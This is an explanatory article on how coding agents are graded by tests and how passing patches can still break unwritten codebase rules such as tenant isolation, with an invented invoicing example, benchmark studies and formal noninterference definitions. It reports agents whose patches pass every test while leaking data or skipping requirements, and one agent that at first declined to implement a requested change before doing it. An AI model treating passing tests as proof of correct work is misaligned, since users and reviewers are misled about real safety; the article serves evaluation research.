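# Testing whether coding agents preserve the unwritten rules of a codebase

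## Coding agents, tests and the rules that tests leave out

A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository (the folder that holds a program's source code and the record of its changes), edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. People judge its work mostly by running tests, which are short programs that call the software with chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. Software also depends on rules that aren't written in any task description or test. For example, when several companies share one system, one company's data must never reach another, and a paid invoice must never become a draft again. An agent can do everything its user asked and pass every test but still break such a rule. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to measure how often this happens.

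### From task to patch

A coding agent combines a language model, which takes in text and produces text, with a harness, an ordinary program that carries out the actions the model requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a final message. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

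Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how the agent typically handles the request "fix the failing tests". It runs the test suite, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. The agent therefore uses tests to judge whether its work is finished before anyone else grades the result.

According to the same guide, the agent can read the project's files, anything a terminal command can show, the recent history of changes, and a file of project instructions that the harness loads in every session. A rule in the instruction file therefore reaches the model even if the user's request omits it. If the rule shows only in how the existing code is written, the model has to open the right files to see it. If the rule exists only in a colleague's memory, the model has to ask. Even a stated rule can be lost in a long session, because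 the harness summarizes old conversation when space runs short, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may not be kept.

When it finishes, the agent submits a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) defines the patch as the difference between the repository before the agent's first action and after its last, and the trajectory as the sequence of actions and results in between. A benchmark usually grades the patch and ignores the trajectory.

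### How a benchmark grades the patch

The usual method goes back to *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of programming tasks built from real project history. Jimenez and colleagues gathered about 90,000 pull requests (changes proposed by developers) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They selected those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue (a user's bug report or feature request) and that also changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests with and without each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

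In each task, the model receives the issue text and the whole codebase from before the fix. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the developers' own solution changes about 33 lines. Almost all the rules a good solution has to respect are therefore in the code, if they are written down at all.

Grading starts from a clean copy of that old codebase. The grader applies the agent's patch, then the developers' changes to the test files, and runs two groups of tests:

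- *Fail-to-pass* tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. They check whether the patch does what the issue asks.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests passed both before and after. They check whether the patch has damaged something that used to work, and a typical task has about 50 of them.

The patch counts as "resolved" only if every test in both groups passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and a missing patch all score zero. *SWE-Touch* (2026) defines a resolved task as one where *V*(*R*) = 1, where *R* is the repository as the agent leaves it and *V* is the verdict of the two groups of tests. Tests that the agent writes do not affect *V*. Goel and colleagues found that 81.5% of the successful patches they studied edit a test file, but the grader resets those files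 before it runs anything.

Scores on this measure have risen steeply. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks, but it worked from excerpts of the code and could not run anything. The 18 models that Goel and colleagues ran as agents in 2026 resolved between 64.0% and 89.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that professional developers had screened.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *TESTJACK* that nearly all coding benchmarks still grade this way. They also found that 34.4% of the passing attempts they audited on five benchmarks violated a requirement of the task. Their audit checks each patch against the requirements that the task description states, or implies when read with the project's documented behaviour. Even this stricter check does not cover rules found in neither source.

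### Oracles, specifications and invariants

The parts of a test help explain why a passing patch can be wrong. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) lists four: an input, the program, the output, and the oracle, which decides whether the output is right. In the paper's example, a function that checks whether a year is a leap year returns false for 1900. To accept that answer, the oracle needs a source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year, even though it is divisible by four. An oracle can be an assertion in a test, a written specification, a second program that should agree with the first, or a person looking at the screen.

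Mughal and Bilal define a specification as an explicit, inspectable description of intended behaviour, such as a requirement, a comment that documents a function, or a contract between two components. They do not treat a project's existing tests as a specification by default. The tools in their review use such tests as a record of what the code does now, which helps catch later changes but not mistakes that were already there when someone wrote the tests.

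*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, is the standard survey of the subject. It defines an oracle as a partial function *D* that takes a sequence of test activity (things done to the program and things observed in response) and returns true, false or, for some sequences, nothing. It also defines an ideal oracle *G*, the ground truth, which gives the right answer for every sequence but which nobody has except in trivial cases. *D* is sound if it accepts only sequences that are truly acceptable, that is, if *D*(*a*) implies *G*(*a*) for every sequence *a*.

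A benchmark's tests can be sound about every sequence they run and still mislead. "Resolved" describes the whole patch, so people read it as if *D* had also accepted every sequence that the tests leave out. The tests leave out many. Goel and colleagues reverted developers' own patches one block at a time, and for a third of the code blocks, every task test still passed.

The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Barr and colleagues point out that nearly four decades of research on generating test inputs automatically had not settled how to check the outputs. A test used to grade an agent can reject only behaviour that someone has encoded as wrong. Even the simplest oracle, which fails any program that crashes, depends on someone's decision that a crash is a failure. Where no encoded oracle applies, the last resort is a person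 familiar with the norms of the business.

Castle and Rubeck (2026), in *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*, describe this problem from inside a company that uses coding agents. The agent makes a change that closes the gap named in the prompt, matches the local style and passes the available tests. A subject-matter expert then sees that the change breaches a policy that no file in the repository records. "A test checks behavior that has been encoded," Castle and Rubeck write, and their own small trial supports this. On a synthetic application, an agent running GPT-5.4-mini produced an implementation from the raw recorded examples. The implementation passed all 8 of those examples but only 14 of 21 held-back cases. The trial used one model and one order of cases, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't estimate how often agents go wrong.

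Many of these rules are invariants, conditions that must hold in every state the program can reach or across every run. MIT's course notes *Abstraction Functions & Rep Invariants* (2022) begin with a simple example: inside a loop over a list, the position counter is never negative and is always smaller than the length of the list. Because a test covers only one run or a few, it can show that an invariant fails, but passing doesn't show that the invariant holds in states the test didn't reach.

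The same notes give an example of an invariant that the code's data types do not reveal. A class stores a set of characters as a string, and its "add" operation appends the new character. This is correct if the string may contain duplicates. But if the original programmer decided that it may not, and wrote a "remove" operation that stops at the first match, then "add" has a bug, because a letter added twice and removed once is still in the set. The type is a string in both cases, so a newcomer can learn which rule applies only from a comment or by reading the other operations closely.

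This difficulty is much older than AI agents. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (1999) observed in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* that invariants in real programs are "usually implicit", which makes it all too easy for programmers to introduce errors when they change the code. For a coding agent, an implicit invariant is one that the software's owners rely on but the task does not state.

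### An invoicing service

An invented example shows the whole failure in a few lines. Several companies use one online invoicing service. Engineers call each such customer a tenant, and the rule that tenants can neither see nor change each other's data is tenant isolation. All the invoices sit in a single database table. Each has an `id`, a `tenant_id` that records which company it belongs to, a `total` and a `status`. The status may change only in these ways:

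| Current status | Allowed next status |
|---|---|
| draft | sent, void |
| sent | paid, void |
| paid | none (final) |
| void | none (final) |

Every existing page that displays invoices gets them through one helper function, which keeps only the rows that belong to the caller's company:

```python
def visible_invoices(db, user):
    return db.query(Invoice).filter(Invoice.tenant_id == user.tenant_id)
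```

No document says that new code must use this helper. The programmers on the team simply always do.

A user now asks a coding agent to let customers select some invoices and download them as a CSV file, a plain-text table that spreadsheet programs can open. The web page will send the ids of the selected invoices. The agent writes:

```python
def export_csv(db, user, invoice_ids):
    rows = db.query(Invoice).filter(Invoice.id.in_(invoice_ids)).all()
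    return to_csv(rows)
```

The function fetches the invoices with the requested ids and turns them into a file. It receives `user` and never uses it. The test for the new feature creates one company with three invoices, requests two of them and checks that exactly those two come back:

```python
def test_export_returns_selected_invoices(db):
    user = make_user(db, tenant_id=1)
    a, b, c = [make_invoice(db, tenant_id=1) for _ in range(3)]
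    assert ids_in(export_csv(db, user, [a.id, b.id])) == {a.id, b.id}
```

This test failed before the patch, because there was no export, and it passes now. The older tests also pass, since the patch doesn't change the code they exercise. Even a test of tenant isolation on the invoice list would pass, because the list still goes through the helper that the new export bypasses. By the definition above, *V*(*R*) = 1 and the task is resolved.

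Meanwhile, any customer can send the service the id of another company's invoice and receive that invoice. If the service numbers its invoices in order, valid ids are easy to guess.

The correct version differs in one expression:

```python
    rows = visible_invoices(db, user).filter(Invoice.id.in_(invoice_ids)).all()
```

More tests of the same kind would not distinguish the two versions. The agent's function returns every invoice whose id is in the request, while the correct one also requires the invoice's `tenant_id` to match the caller's. When the database holds only one company's invoices and the caller belongs to that company, every row meets this extra condition, so the two functions produce the same file for every possible list of ids.

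A test can expose the leak only if its data includes a second company and one company requests the other's invoice. A developer on the team could write this test in a minute, but one who sends the export through `visible_invoices` out of habit has little reason to think of it. A benchmark would use that developer's tests to grade the agent.

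## When breaking an unwritten rule counts as an error

The invoice export that the agent wrote leaked data between customers, but nobody had told the agent about the tenant isolation rule. Whether the leak counts as the agent's error depends on where, if anywhere, it could have found the rule.

### Four grades of rule

The invariants that a program's owners rely on fall into four grades, according to the easiest place for the agent to find them.

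| Grade | Where the rule appears | Example from the invoicing service |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stated | In the task | The user writes: "customers may export only their own invoices" |
| 2. Documented | In a repository document, but not in the task | A contributor guide requires every invoice query to use `visible_invoices` |
| 3. Evidenced | Only in code, database schema, tests or project history | Every existing page uses `visible_invoices`, and no document mentions it |
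| 4. Unrecorded | Only in people's heads | The finance director has promised an auditor that exports will never include void invoices |

Documented, evidenced and unrecorded rules are all implicit, because the task doesn't mention them. A rule's grade can change with the task and with what the agent can access. If the user mentions tenant isolation, that rule becomes stated. If the contributor guide is on an internal website that the agent can't open, the guide no longer counts as documentation.

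*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives real examples from 121 tasks in six Python projects. The contributor guide for Jinja, a library that fills in text templates, requires every code change to have an entry in the changelog, the list of changes in each release. An agent running Qwen 3.5 Flash added an option to one of Jinja's functions, wrote tests, updated the function's description and passed all 171 functional tests. It didn't update the changelog, which the task hadn't mentioned.

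Their other example is an evidenced rule in Tiktoken, a library that splits text into the units language models process. Its fast Rust encoder rejects text that contains surrogates, character codes that are meaningful only in pairs. The existing Python code catches the error, repairs the text and tries again, and a comment explains why. An agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash added a way to encode text in overlapping chunks, but its new code called the Rust encoder directly, without the repair. The code passed all 18 functional tests but failed a separate check for the rule. The task required the agent to keep the repair in the old code path but didn't mention the new one.

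Task descriptions often omit project rules. He and colleagues paired each task with the project rules that apply to it, and in 670 of the 1,024 pairs they labelled the rule as not explicitly stated in the task description. When they reviewed a sample of 84 pairs, they found that the description stated the rule fully in 11, partly in 20 and not at all in 53. It is therefore often unclear whether a rule counts as stated or implicit.

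### What makes a rule recoverable

An implicit invariant is recoverable if a careful reader could infer it from the material available to the agent. The reader is a competent programmer who knows how software and businesses usually work but is new to the project and has no private information about it. The material includes every file and record the agent could have opened, so a rule can be recoverable even if the agent never looked at the evidence for it.

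The reader must also be able to tell that the rule applies to the change. He et al. write a rule as *n* = (*r*, *s*, *c*, *e*), where *r* is the required behaviour, *s* the files it governs, *c* the condition that activates it and *e* any exception. In Tiktoken, *r* is easy to find because the repair code is visible. The agent also had to work out that *c* covers any new code that passes text to the Rust encoder.

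Documented rules are usually recoverable. Evidenced rules are recoverable only if the evidence is strong enough, and unrecorded rules are not recoverable at all.

Yao and colleagues, whose audit of passing patches the previous section described, measure recoverability by how many of the tested models meet a requirement. For a requirement *q* that the prompt implies but doesn't state, they write a test and say that a model "skips" *q* if most of its otherwise passing attempts fail that test. They then compute *ρ*(*q*), the share of models that skip *q*. If *ρ*(*q*) is at most 1/2, they treat the requirement as inferable and count failures against the agent. If it is higher, they attribute them to the prompt. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark have underspecified prompts.

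Yao and colleagues warn that a model may recognize a requirement and still skip it, for instance because the harness tells it to make minimal changes. If most models leak data between tenants, the rule would classify the failure as a defect of the prompt and drop it from the results. A safer method is to give several programmers the repository and the task, without the hidden tests, and ask them which rules the change must respect.

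### What does not count as an implicit invariant

**Ambiguous requests.** Sometimes a request has two reasonable readings and the owners rely on neither. One DeepSWE task requires alerts that mark a failed service as recovered after a set number of successful checks. The prompt doesn't specify whether the program should reset its count of successes before or after it reports the recovery. The reference solution reports 0, while all seven attempts that Yao and colleagues audited report 2, the number of successes that triggered the recovery. Both are coherent, so a test that accepts only 0 measures whether the agent guessed an arbitrary choice.

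**Style and contribution conventions.** Jinja's maintainers care about its changelog rule, but breaking it doesn't change how the program runs, so it is a contribution rule rather than an invariant. With no extra guidance, the three models that He and colleagues tested (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) complied with 88% to 96% of the rules about behaviour, compatibility and interfaces, but only 25% to 34% of the rules about tests, documentation, changelogs and style. Most of the failures were in the second group, although the combined compliance rate of 58% to 66% could give the impression that agents often break the program's behaviour. The high score on behavioural rules should also be interpreted cautiously, because agents often satisfy those rules simply by making the requested feature work.

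**Accidental regularities.** A pattern in the code may not be a rule. In Jinja, the functions `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max` return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. He et al. describe the plausible guess that every function that reduces a list to a single value does the same. That guess is too broad, because `sum` normally returns zero and `join` returns an empty string. It holds only for functions that pick out one element of the list. A pattern without counterexamples may still be one that nobody relies on. If every page of the invoicing service happens to list the newest invoice first, an export in another order may harm nobody.

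**General good practice**, such as validating input, applies to almost any program, and a reviewer can often spot a breach without knowing the project. An invariant depends on what a particular project's owners rely on. In the invoicing service, a paid invoice is final. Another company might reopen paid invoices to correct them, and a code change that allowed this would be correct in its codebase. The categories overlap. Keeping customers' data apart is good practice everywhere, but only the repository shows that `tenant_id` marks the boundary and `visible_invoices` enforces it.

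### The argument that the agent is not at fault

There is a simple argument for excusing the agent that wrote the export:

1. An agent is at fault for breaking a rule only if it could have known the rule.
2. Nobody can know a rule that nobody wrote down.
3. Therefore an agent is never at fault for breaking an unwritten rule.

"Fault" here means a mark against the agent's performance, and the argument doesn't depend on software deserving moral blame. Philosophers have studied the first premise closely in the human case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* describes views on which people can be responsible for a wrong they didn't know they were committing if they should and could have known. What they could have known depends on the available evidence, their opportunity to process it and their mental capacities. In a standard example,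 a mother leaves her dog in a hot car, gets caught up in a long dispute at her children's school and forgets the dog. Most people would blame her even though she never decided to harm it.

On stricter views, ignorance is an excuse unless the person is to blame for it, for example because they neglected a duty to inquire. A coding agent that can search a repository and doesn't would fail even that standard. The analogy with people doesn't extend to differences in ability. A person who can't notice something may have an excuse, but a benchmark is meant to measure ability, so it has to judge every model against the same reference reader.

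The first premise is therefore reasonable, but the second is false for recoverable rules, because people can learn rules that nobody has written down. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people must have been avoiding it, and the robot can infer that it should too. The example comes from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, in which Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue that a place where people have been acting is already arranged to suit what they want. The same is true of a working codebase, so if every page of the invoicing service filters by company, the most likely explanation is that somebody wanted it that way.

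People also read unwritten rules into ordinary agreements. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a worker paid for each box carried across a room. When a vase that the contract doesn't mention appears in the way, the worker walks around it, because law and custom add implied terms to human contracts. The employer therefore doesn't need to list every object in the room.

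One objection comes from benchmark design. *Relic* (2026) audits benchmark validity on the principle that "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be." If a public specification requires support only for JSON and CSV files, a hidden test can fairly use an unseen JSON file but not a YAML file. On this view, a hidden test of an unwritten rule such as tenant isolation also looks unfair.

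The disagreement is about what counts as the agent's specification. If it is only the task text, every implicit invariant is a hidden requirement, but if it includes the repository, any rule recoverable from the repository is available to the agent and only the test for it is hidden. The broader reading fits how people use coding agents, since users provide the repository so that the new code will work with it. Tenant isolation also differs from the YAML case because YAML support would be an addition, whereas tenant isolation already existed and the agent's patch broke it.

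The second premise holds for unrecorded rules. Nothing in the repository indicates the finance director's promise, so an agent that exports a void invoice hasn't misread anything or reasoned badly. The same is true of the unrecorded policy in Castle and Rubeck's example. The agent might still be at fault for not asking, but only if something in the task or the code gave it a reason to ask.

### Skill and harm are separate measurements

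Whether a patch causes harm depends only on whether it broke a rule that was in force. If a patch puts void invoices in an export that was promised to exclude them, the auditor has the same complaint whether or not the agent could have known about the promise. A skill score should count the violation only if the agent could have discovered the rule, because otherwise it penalizes the agent for not knowing something it had no way to learn.

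Someone comparing two models should count only breaches of recoverable rules. A company deciding whether to merge agents' patches without review should count all breaches, including those of unrecorded rules, since its customers will bear the consequences. A better model may recover more rules from the code, but no model can recover an unrecorded rule until somebody records it, for example after an expert rejects a patch. Hidden tests can provide both counts, and *SWE-Gate* (2026) already scores constraints separately from functional success, but the evaluator has to label each rule's grade before running the tests.

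### DevIntent and the rule nobody could guess

Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, set out to measure how often generated code violates what a developer wanted but didn't say. They took 49 problems from HumanEval+, a public collection of short Python exercises. For each one, they wrote a full description, then removed some of its requirements to produce a vaguer prompt. Each problem has one "stated" test for the requirements left in the vaguer prompt and up to three hidden tests for the removed ones.

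Each model wrote five solutions per problem. The Intent Violation Rate (IVR) for a problem is

IVR = *n*<sub>violating</sub> / *n*<sub>stated passed</sub>

where *n*<sub>stated passed</sub> is the number of solutions that pass the stated test and *n*<sub>violating</sub> is the number of those that fail at least one hidden test. The overall figure is the average across all problems with at least one solution that passed the stated test.

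| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions passing the stated test | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Intent Violation Rate | 54.5% | 63.5% |
| 95% confidence interval | 40.4–68.1% | 50.0–76.5% |
| Problems counted | 47 | 46 |
| Problems with an IVR of exactly 0 or 1 | 45 | 42 |

The confidence intervals overlap, so the results don't establish that one model is better than the other. The last row shows that on nearly every problem, either all of a model's passing solutions violated the hidden requirements or none did. Haing and colleagues rightly conclude that the violations are systematic rather than random. But a requirement that nobody could infer would produce the same pattern, because every solution would miss it.

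One of the problems is clearly of this sort. The vague prompt asks for a sorted copy of a list of non-negative integers. In the full description, the order is ascending if the sum of the first and last elements is odd, and descending if it is even. The stated test uses a list that starts with 2 and ends with 5, so the expected order is ascending. The hidden test adds a 6 to the end of the list, which makes the expected order descending. Nothing in the prompt or the stated test indicates this rule, and any sensible programmer would sort the list in ascending order both times. All ten solutions, five from each model, failed.

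Another prompt specifies a function that swaps the case of each letter and leaves other characters unchanged. The hidden test requires the function to return "4321" for "1234", because the full description includes a rule to reverse any string without letters. A function that follows the prompt most faithfully therefore fails the test.

These cases weaken the headline figure as a measure of skill. Excluding the sorting problem lowers Sonnet's rate only from 54.5% to 53.5%, and excluding the letter-swapping problem as well lowers it to 52.4%. But on 25 problems, every passing solution from both Sonnet and GPT-4.1 failed a hidden test. If none of those hidden requirements were recoverable, only the other 22 problems would count, and Sonnet's rate on them is about 3%. The rate for recoverable requirements could therefore be anywhere from about 3% to more than 50%, depending on how a careful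 reader would classify each problem.

Haing and colleagues checked that the reference solutions pass all the hidden tests. This shows that code can meet the requirements, but not that a reader could infer them from the vague prompt. A low IVR can also mislead. When the prompt asked for the prime factors of a number, both models met a hidden requirement for ascending order every time, because the usual method finds the smallest factors first. They may have met the requirement without inferring it.

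The figure is easier to defend as a measure of mismatch, because a developer who really wanted the odd sorting rule would have received the wrong function. But a single annotator judged what the developer wanted, and Haing and colleagues present IVR as a relative diagnostic.

DevIntent also tests models on single functions, not agents working in repositories. The models had no existing code to read, no callers to inspect and no project history. If the prompt left out a requirement, they could infer it only from general knowledge. The results therefore don't measure how well an agent infers a rule from evidence in a codebase.

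### When the task is to remove the rule

So far the right patch has always preserved the invariant, but sometimes the user wants the invariant removed. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes such a task in a 717,725-line code editor extension. The extension runs an AI coding agent in a panel, and its code assumed that the panel would stay open while a request was running, so closing the panel stopped the request. Abenhaïm wanted the request to continue, and the panel to show the live output again when the user reopened it.

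The request described this goal in terms of what the user would see and didn't list the code that depended on the old rule. The agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, first wrote a specification covering 110 files. Over 14 rounds, fresh sessions compared the specification with the source code and made about 85 corrections, and the scope grew to 160 files. When asked to implement the specification, the agent at first changed nothing and replied that a partial change would leave the repository inconsistent. It then did the work in three stages. Another 17 rounds of checking the code against the specification led to 116 more corrections, and the last two rounds found nothing to correct. The final change touched 189 files.

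Once closing the panel no longer stopped a request, the code had to satisfy new invariants. The reopened panel had to show all the text generated so far, without repeating any. The user also needed a separate stop button, which had to appear only while the panel was hidden and the request was still running. A correct patch would fail an old test asserting that closing the panel ends the request. An evaluator therefore has to decide, for each task, which invariants the requested change removes and which still apply.

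Abenhaïm reports no bugs in about thirty later sessions, and the project's existing unit tests showed no regression. However, this is a single case on a private codebase, reported by the developer whose company distributes the agent. It shows that an agent can make such a change, but not how often it would succeed.

### Keeping the rule, breaking it or asking

An agent should keep a recoverable rule if the request doesn't mention the rule and the agent can do the job without breaking it. The invoice export is an easy case because the safe version is no harder to write and gives users everything they asked for.

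When the user clearly asks for a rule to change and has the authority to change it, the agent should break that rule and preserve the others. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the worker in the vase example should keep going if the boxes hold medical equipment that patients urgently need and nobody cares about vases. A fixed instruction never to disturb anything would be wrong in that case.

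Asking makes sense when the request conflicts with the rule and the user may not have noticed. Suppose the user of the invoicing service writes, "Let accountants download invoices for all the companies they work for." The existing helper allows access to only one company. The user may want a new exception to tenant isolation, but the agent can't tell which accountants qualify or who approves the link between an accountant and a company. A wrong guess could expose private records, while a question takes a few minutes. In Castle and Rubeck's method, the agent leaves the files unchanged and asks for clarification when rules conflict or permission is unclear.

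Most benchmarks give an agent no credit for asking about a conflict between a request and an unwritten rule. Nobody is available to answer, and the grader scores an unchanged repository as a failure. An evaluation that includes such conflicts therefore needs either a person or program that can reply, or a scoring rule that accepts a relevant question as a correct result.

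## Tenant isolation, authorization and legal state changes as testable properties

Somebody has to define a breach of a rule before an evaluator can count breaches. The rule "keep customers' data apart" leaves many cases open. For example, a gap in the invoice numbers might reveal how many invoices other companies have issued, and the rule doesn't specify whether that is a breach. The definition also determines how much a tester has to observe. A tester can prove from one run of the program that a user did something forbidden or that a paid invoice became a draft, but can detect some leaks between tenants only by comparing two runs.

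### Tenant isolation

A state is everything the service has stored at one moment. Let A be one tenant and let B stand for all the others. Two states agree on A's data if they contain the same rows belonging to A, however much the rest differs. For reads, tenant isolation then has this form:

If *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> agree on A's data, then for every sequence *w* of requests from A's users, answers<sub>A</sub>(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *w*) = answers<sub>A</sub>(*s*<sub>2</sub>, *w*).

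Suppose invoice 7 belongs to B and its total is $500 in *s*<sub>1</sub> and $900 in *s*<sub>2</sub>. In each state, a user from A requests invoice 7 through the faulty CSV export. The file contains 500 in *s*<sub>1</sub> and 900 in *s*<sub>2</sub>. Only B's data differed, so B's data has reached A. The corrected export produces the same empty file in both states.

Security researchers call this kind of rule noninterference and also apply it outside databases. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) uses it to test whether processors isolate virtual machines. If the attacker's own data is the same in two runs, the attacker's measurements must also be the same, even if the victim's data differs.

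Isolation also has to cover writes. A user from B who voids one of A's invoices has done damage without reading anything. The rule for writes is that any request from B leads to a state that agrees with the previous one on A's data. *MMLA* (2026), a design for a memory system that several tenants share, includes a theorem of this form:

Obs<sub>*t*′</sub>(*T*<sub>*t*</sub>(*M*)) = Obs<sub>*t*′</sub>(*M*)

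Here *M* is the memory, *T*<sub>*t*</sub> is the effect of an event issued by tenant *t*, and Obs<sub>*t*′</sub> is what a different tenant *t*′ can observe. The design also forbids a tenant to evict another tenant's row to make room for its own, which would be a breach even if no request mentioned the other tenant's data. Recording tenant A's rows, sending tenant B's request and comparing the rows afterwards is enough to test writes, provided nobody else is using the database. The tester should check the stored rows, because a reply such as "3 invoices voided" doesn't show whose invoices they were.

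The original definition uses histories of commands instead of pairs of states. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, write *w*<sub>*u*</sub> for what user *u* sees after the history *w*, and *p*<sub>*G*</sub>(*w*) for the same history with every command from group *G* deleted. Group *G* does not interfere with group *G*′ if

*w*<sub>*u*</sub> = *p*<sub>*G*</sub>(*w*)<sub>*u*</sub> for every history *w* and every user *u* in *G*′.

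Together, the rules for reads and writes imply that removing B's requests from any history leaves A's answers unchanged. Suppose we delete B's last request. By the write rule, that request did not change A's data. Only A's requests follow it, so by the read rule A gets the same answers without it. Repeating this step removes all of B's requests, from last to first, without changing A's answers. A tester can therefore check reads and writes separately.

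### When one run is enough

Suppose tenant A's dashboard shows a total of $1,200. This could be the sum of A's own invoices or include one of tenant B's. To find out, the tester needs to know what the dashboard would have shown if B's data had been different.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call the record of one run a trace. A program satisfies a trace property if each of its traces is acceptable by itself. A hyperproperty is a rule about a program's whole set of traces. Noninterference is a hyperproperty but not a trace property, because whether it allows a trace depends on whether the program also has the corresponding trace without the other users' commands.

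A hyperproperty can still be practical to test. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule *k*-safety if a breach never involves more than *k* traces. They prove that such a rule is equivalent to an ordinary rule about a single run of *k* copies of the program side by side. The read rule needs two copies. The tester starts the service twice, loads states that agree on A's data, sends both copies the same requests and asserts that the answers match. A property-based test can generate many such pairs of states.

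The comparison assumes that the service gives the same answers twice if nothing has changed. Real services put times and random ids in their answers, so the tester has to hold the clock and the random seed constant. Accepting any answer that could have arisen by chance would be too lenient. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit at random. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret produces only outputs that the original could also produce, but it leaks the secret every time.

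One run is enough when the tester already knows what the other would show. Suppose B has an invoice addressed to "Quillfeather 8841", a name that appears nowhere in A's data, A's requests or the program. If the name turns up in an answer to A, it must have come from B's record. This method catches the export's leak. It misses leaks that transform the data, such as a count, a total, a sort order or an error message, because the name doesn't appear in them. To catch those, the tester needs a second run or a way to calculate the right answer independently, such as adding up A's own invoices to check A's total.

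Both methods require a correct list of the rows that belong to A. That is easy for the invoice table, which has a `tenant_id` column, but a payments table might refer only to invoices and have no such column. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), a study of tenant isolation in a commercial property-management system, asks whether the software's model of the database matches the real one and whether invariants verified on synthetic inputs also hold on production data. Tests that use only clean synthetic records cannot answer either question.

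The tester must also decide what counts as an answer. The definition in *MMLA*'s theorem is deliberately narrow, whereas *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* includes traces that a program leaves in the hardware. For an invoicing service, the status code and content of each response are a reasonable minimum. Response times vary too much between runs to compare exactly.

### Exceptions to tenant isolation

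Strict noninterference would prevent the invoicing company's support staff from helping anyone, because they read customers' records and change what customers see. Goguen and Meseguer allow for this with a channel, a set of commands through which two groups may affect each other. The test then deletes only the commands outside the channel, and the other group's view must stay the same. In the invoicing service, the channel could be the support console. A may then communicate with support, and support with B, without A's invoices being available to B. The 1992 SRI report *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies* extends the definition to policies of this kind, where permitting flows from A to support and from support to B doesn't permit one from A to B.

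The service might also show every customer the total value of all invoices paid that month. B's data then affects A's answers by design. The tester can allow for this by comparing only states with the same data for A and the same monthly total. Any difference in A's answers is then a leak. This doesn't test whether the total reveals too much. If the service had only two customers, A could subtract its own payments from the total to learn B's. Goguen and Meseguer exclude such inferences from their method, so the owners have to judge them separately.

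Sequential invoice numbers are a less obvious leak. If one counter serves every company, A may create invoice 1041 and then 1045, and infer that other companies created three in between. This breaches the strict rule, because B's requests changed an answer that A received. If the owners accept this leak, the tester can replace each id with its order of appearance before comparing the answers; otherwise, each tenant needs its own counter. An evaluator shouldn't count the leak against an agent if the shared counter was there before the patch.

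An "email already taken" message can reveal that somebody has an account with another company. A tester can check for this by comparing the reply when the other company has a user with that address to the reply when nobody does. Developers can avoid the leak by requiring addresses to be unique only within each company, or by giving the same reply in both cases and sending any further details to the address itself.

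The same comparison applies when A requests an invoice that belongs to B. A service that answers "forbidden" (HTTP status 403) for other companies' invoices and "not found" (404) for unused ids lets A discover which ids exist. In a similar example from Goguen and Meseguer, if other users' commands must not affect what a user sees, and a file didn't exist at the start, the system must always tell that user that the file doesn't exist. Answering "not found" for both B's invoices and unused ids satisfies this rule. Within one company, "forbidden" can be more helpful, since a clerk who sees an invoice in a list already knows it exists. A hidden test for leaked invoice contents should accept either status code unless the existing code consistently uses one of them.

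### Authorization

Tenant isolation separates companies, while authorization also governs what people inside one company may do. The basic definition is a relation, permitted(*user*, *action*, *resource*), which is true exactly when the user may perform the action on the resource. Suppose everyone in a company may read its invoices but only accountants may mark them as paid:

- permitted(*u*, read, *i*) is true if *u* and *i* have the same `tenant_id`.
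- permitted(*u*, mark_paid, *i*) is true if *u* and *i* have the same `tenant_id` and *u* is an accountant.

Whenever the program performs an action for a user, the relation must have been true in the state just before. The timing matters because a clerk who illegally promotes himself to accountant would have the right role afterwards. Clarkson and Schneider also use the previous state in their definition of access control, and they classify it as a trace property, so one run in which a clerk marks an invoice as paid is enough to prove a breach.

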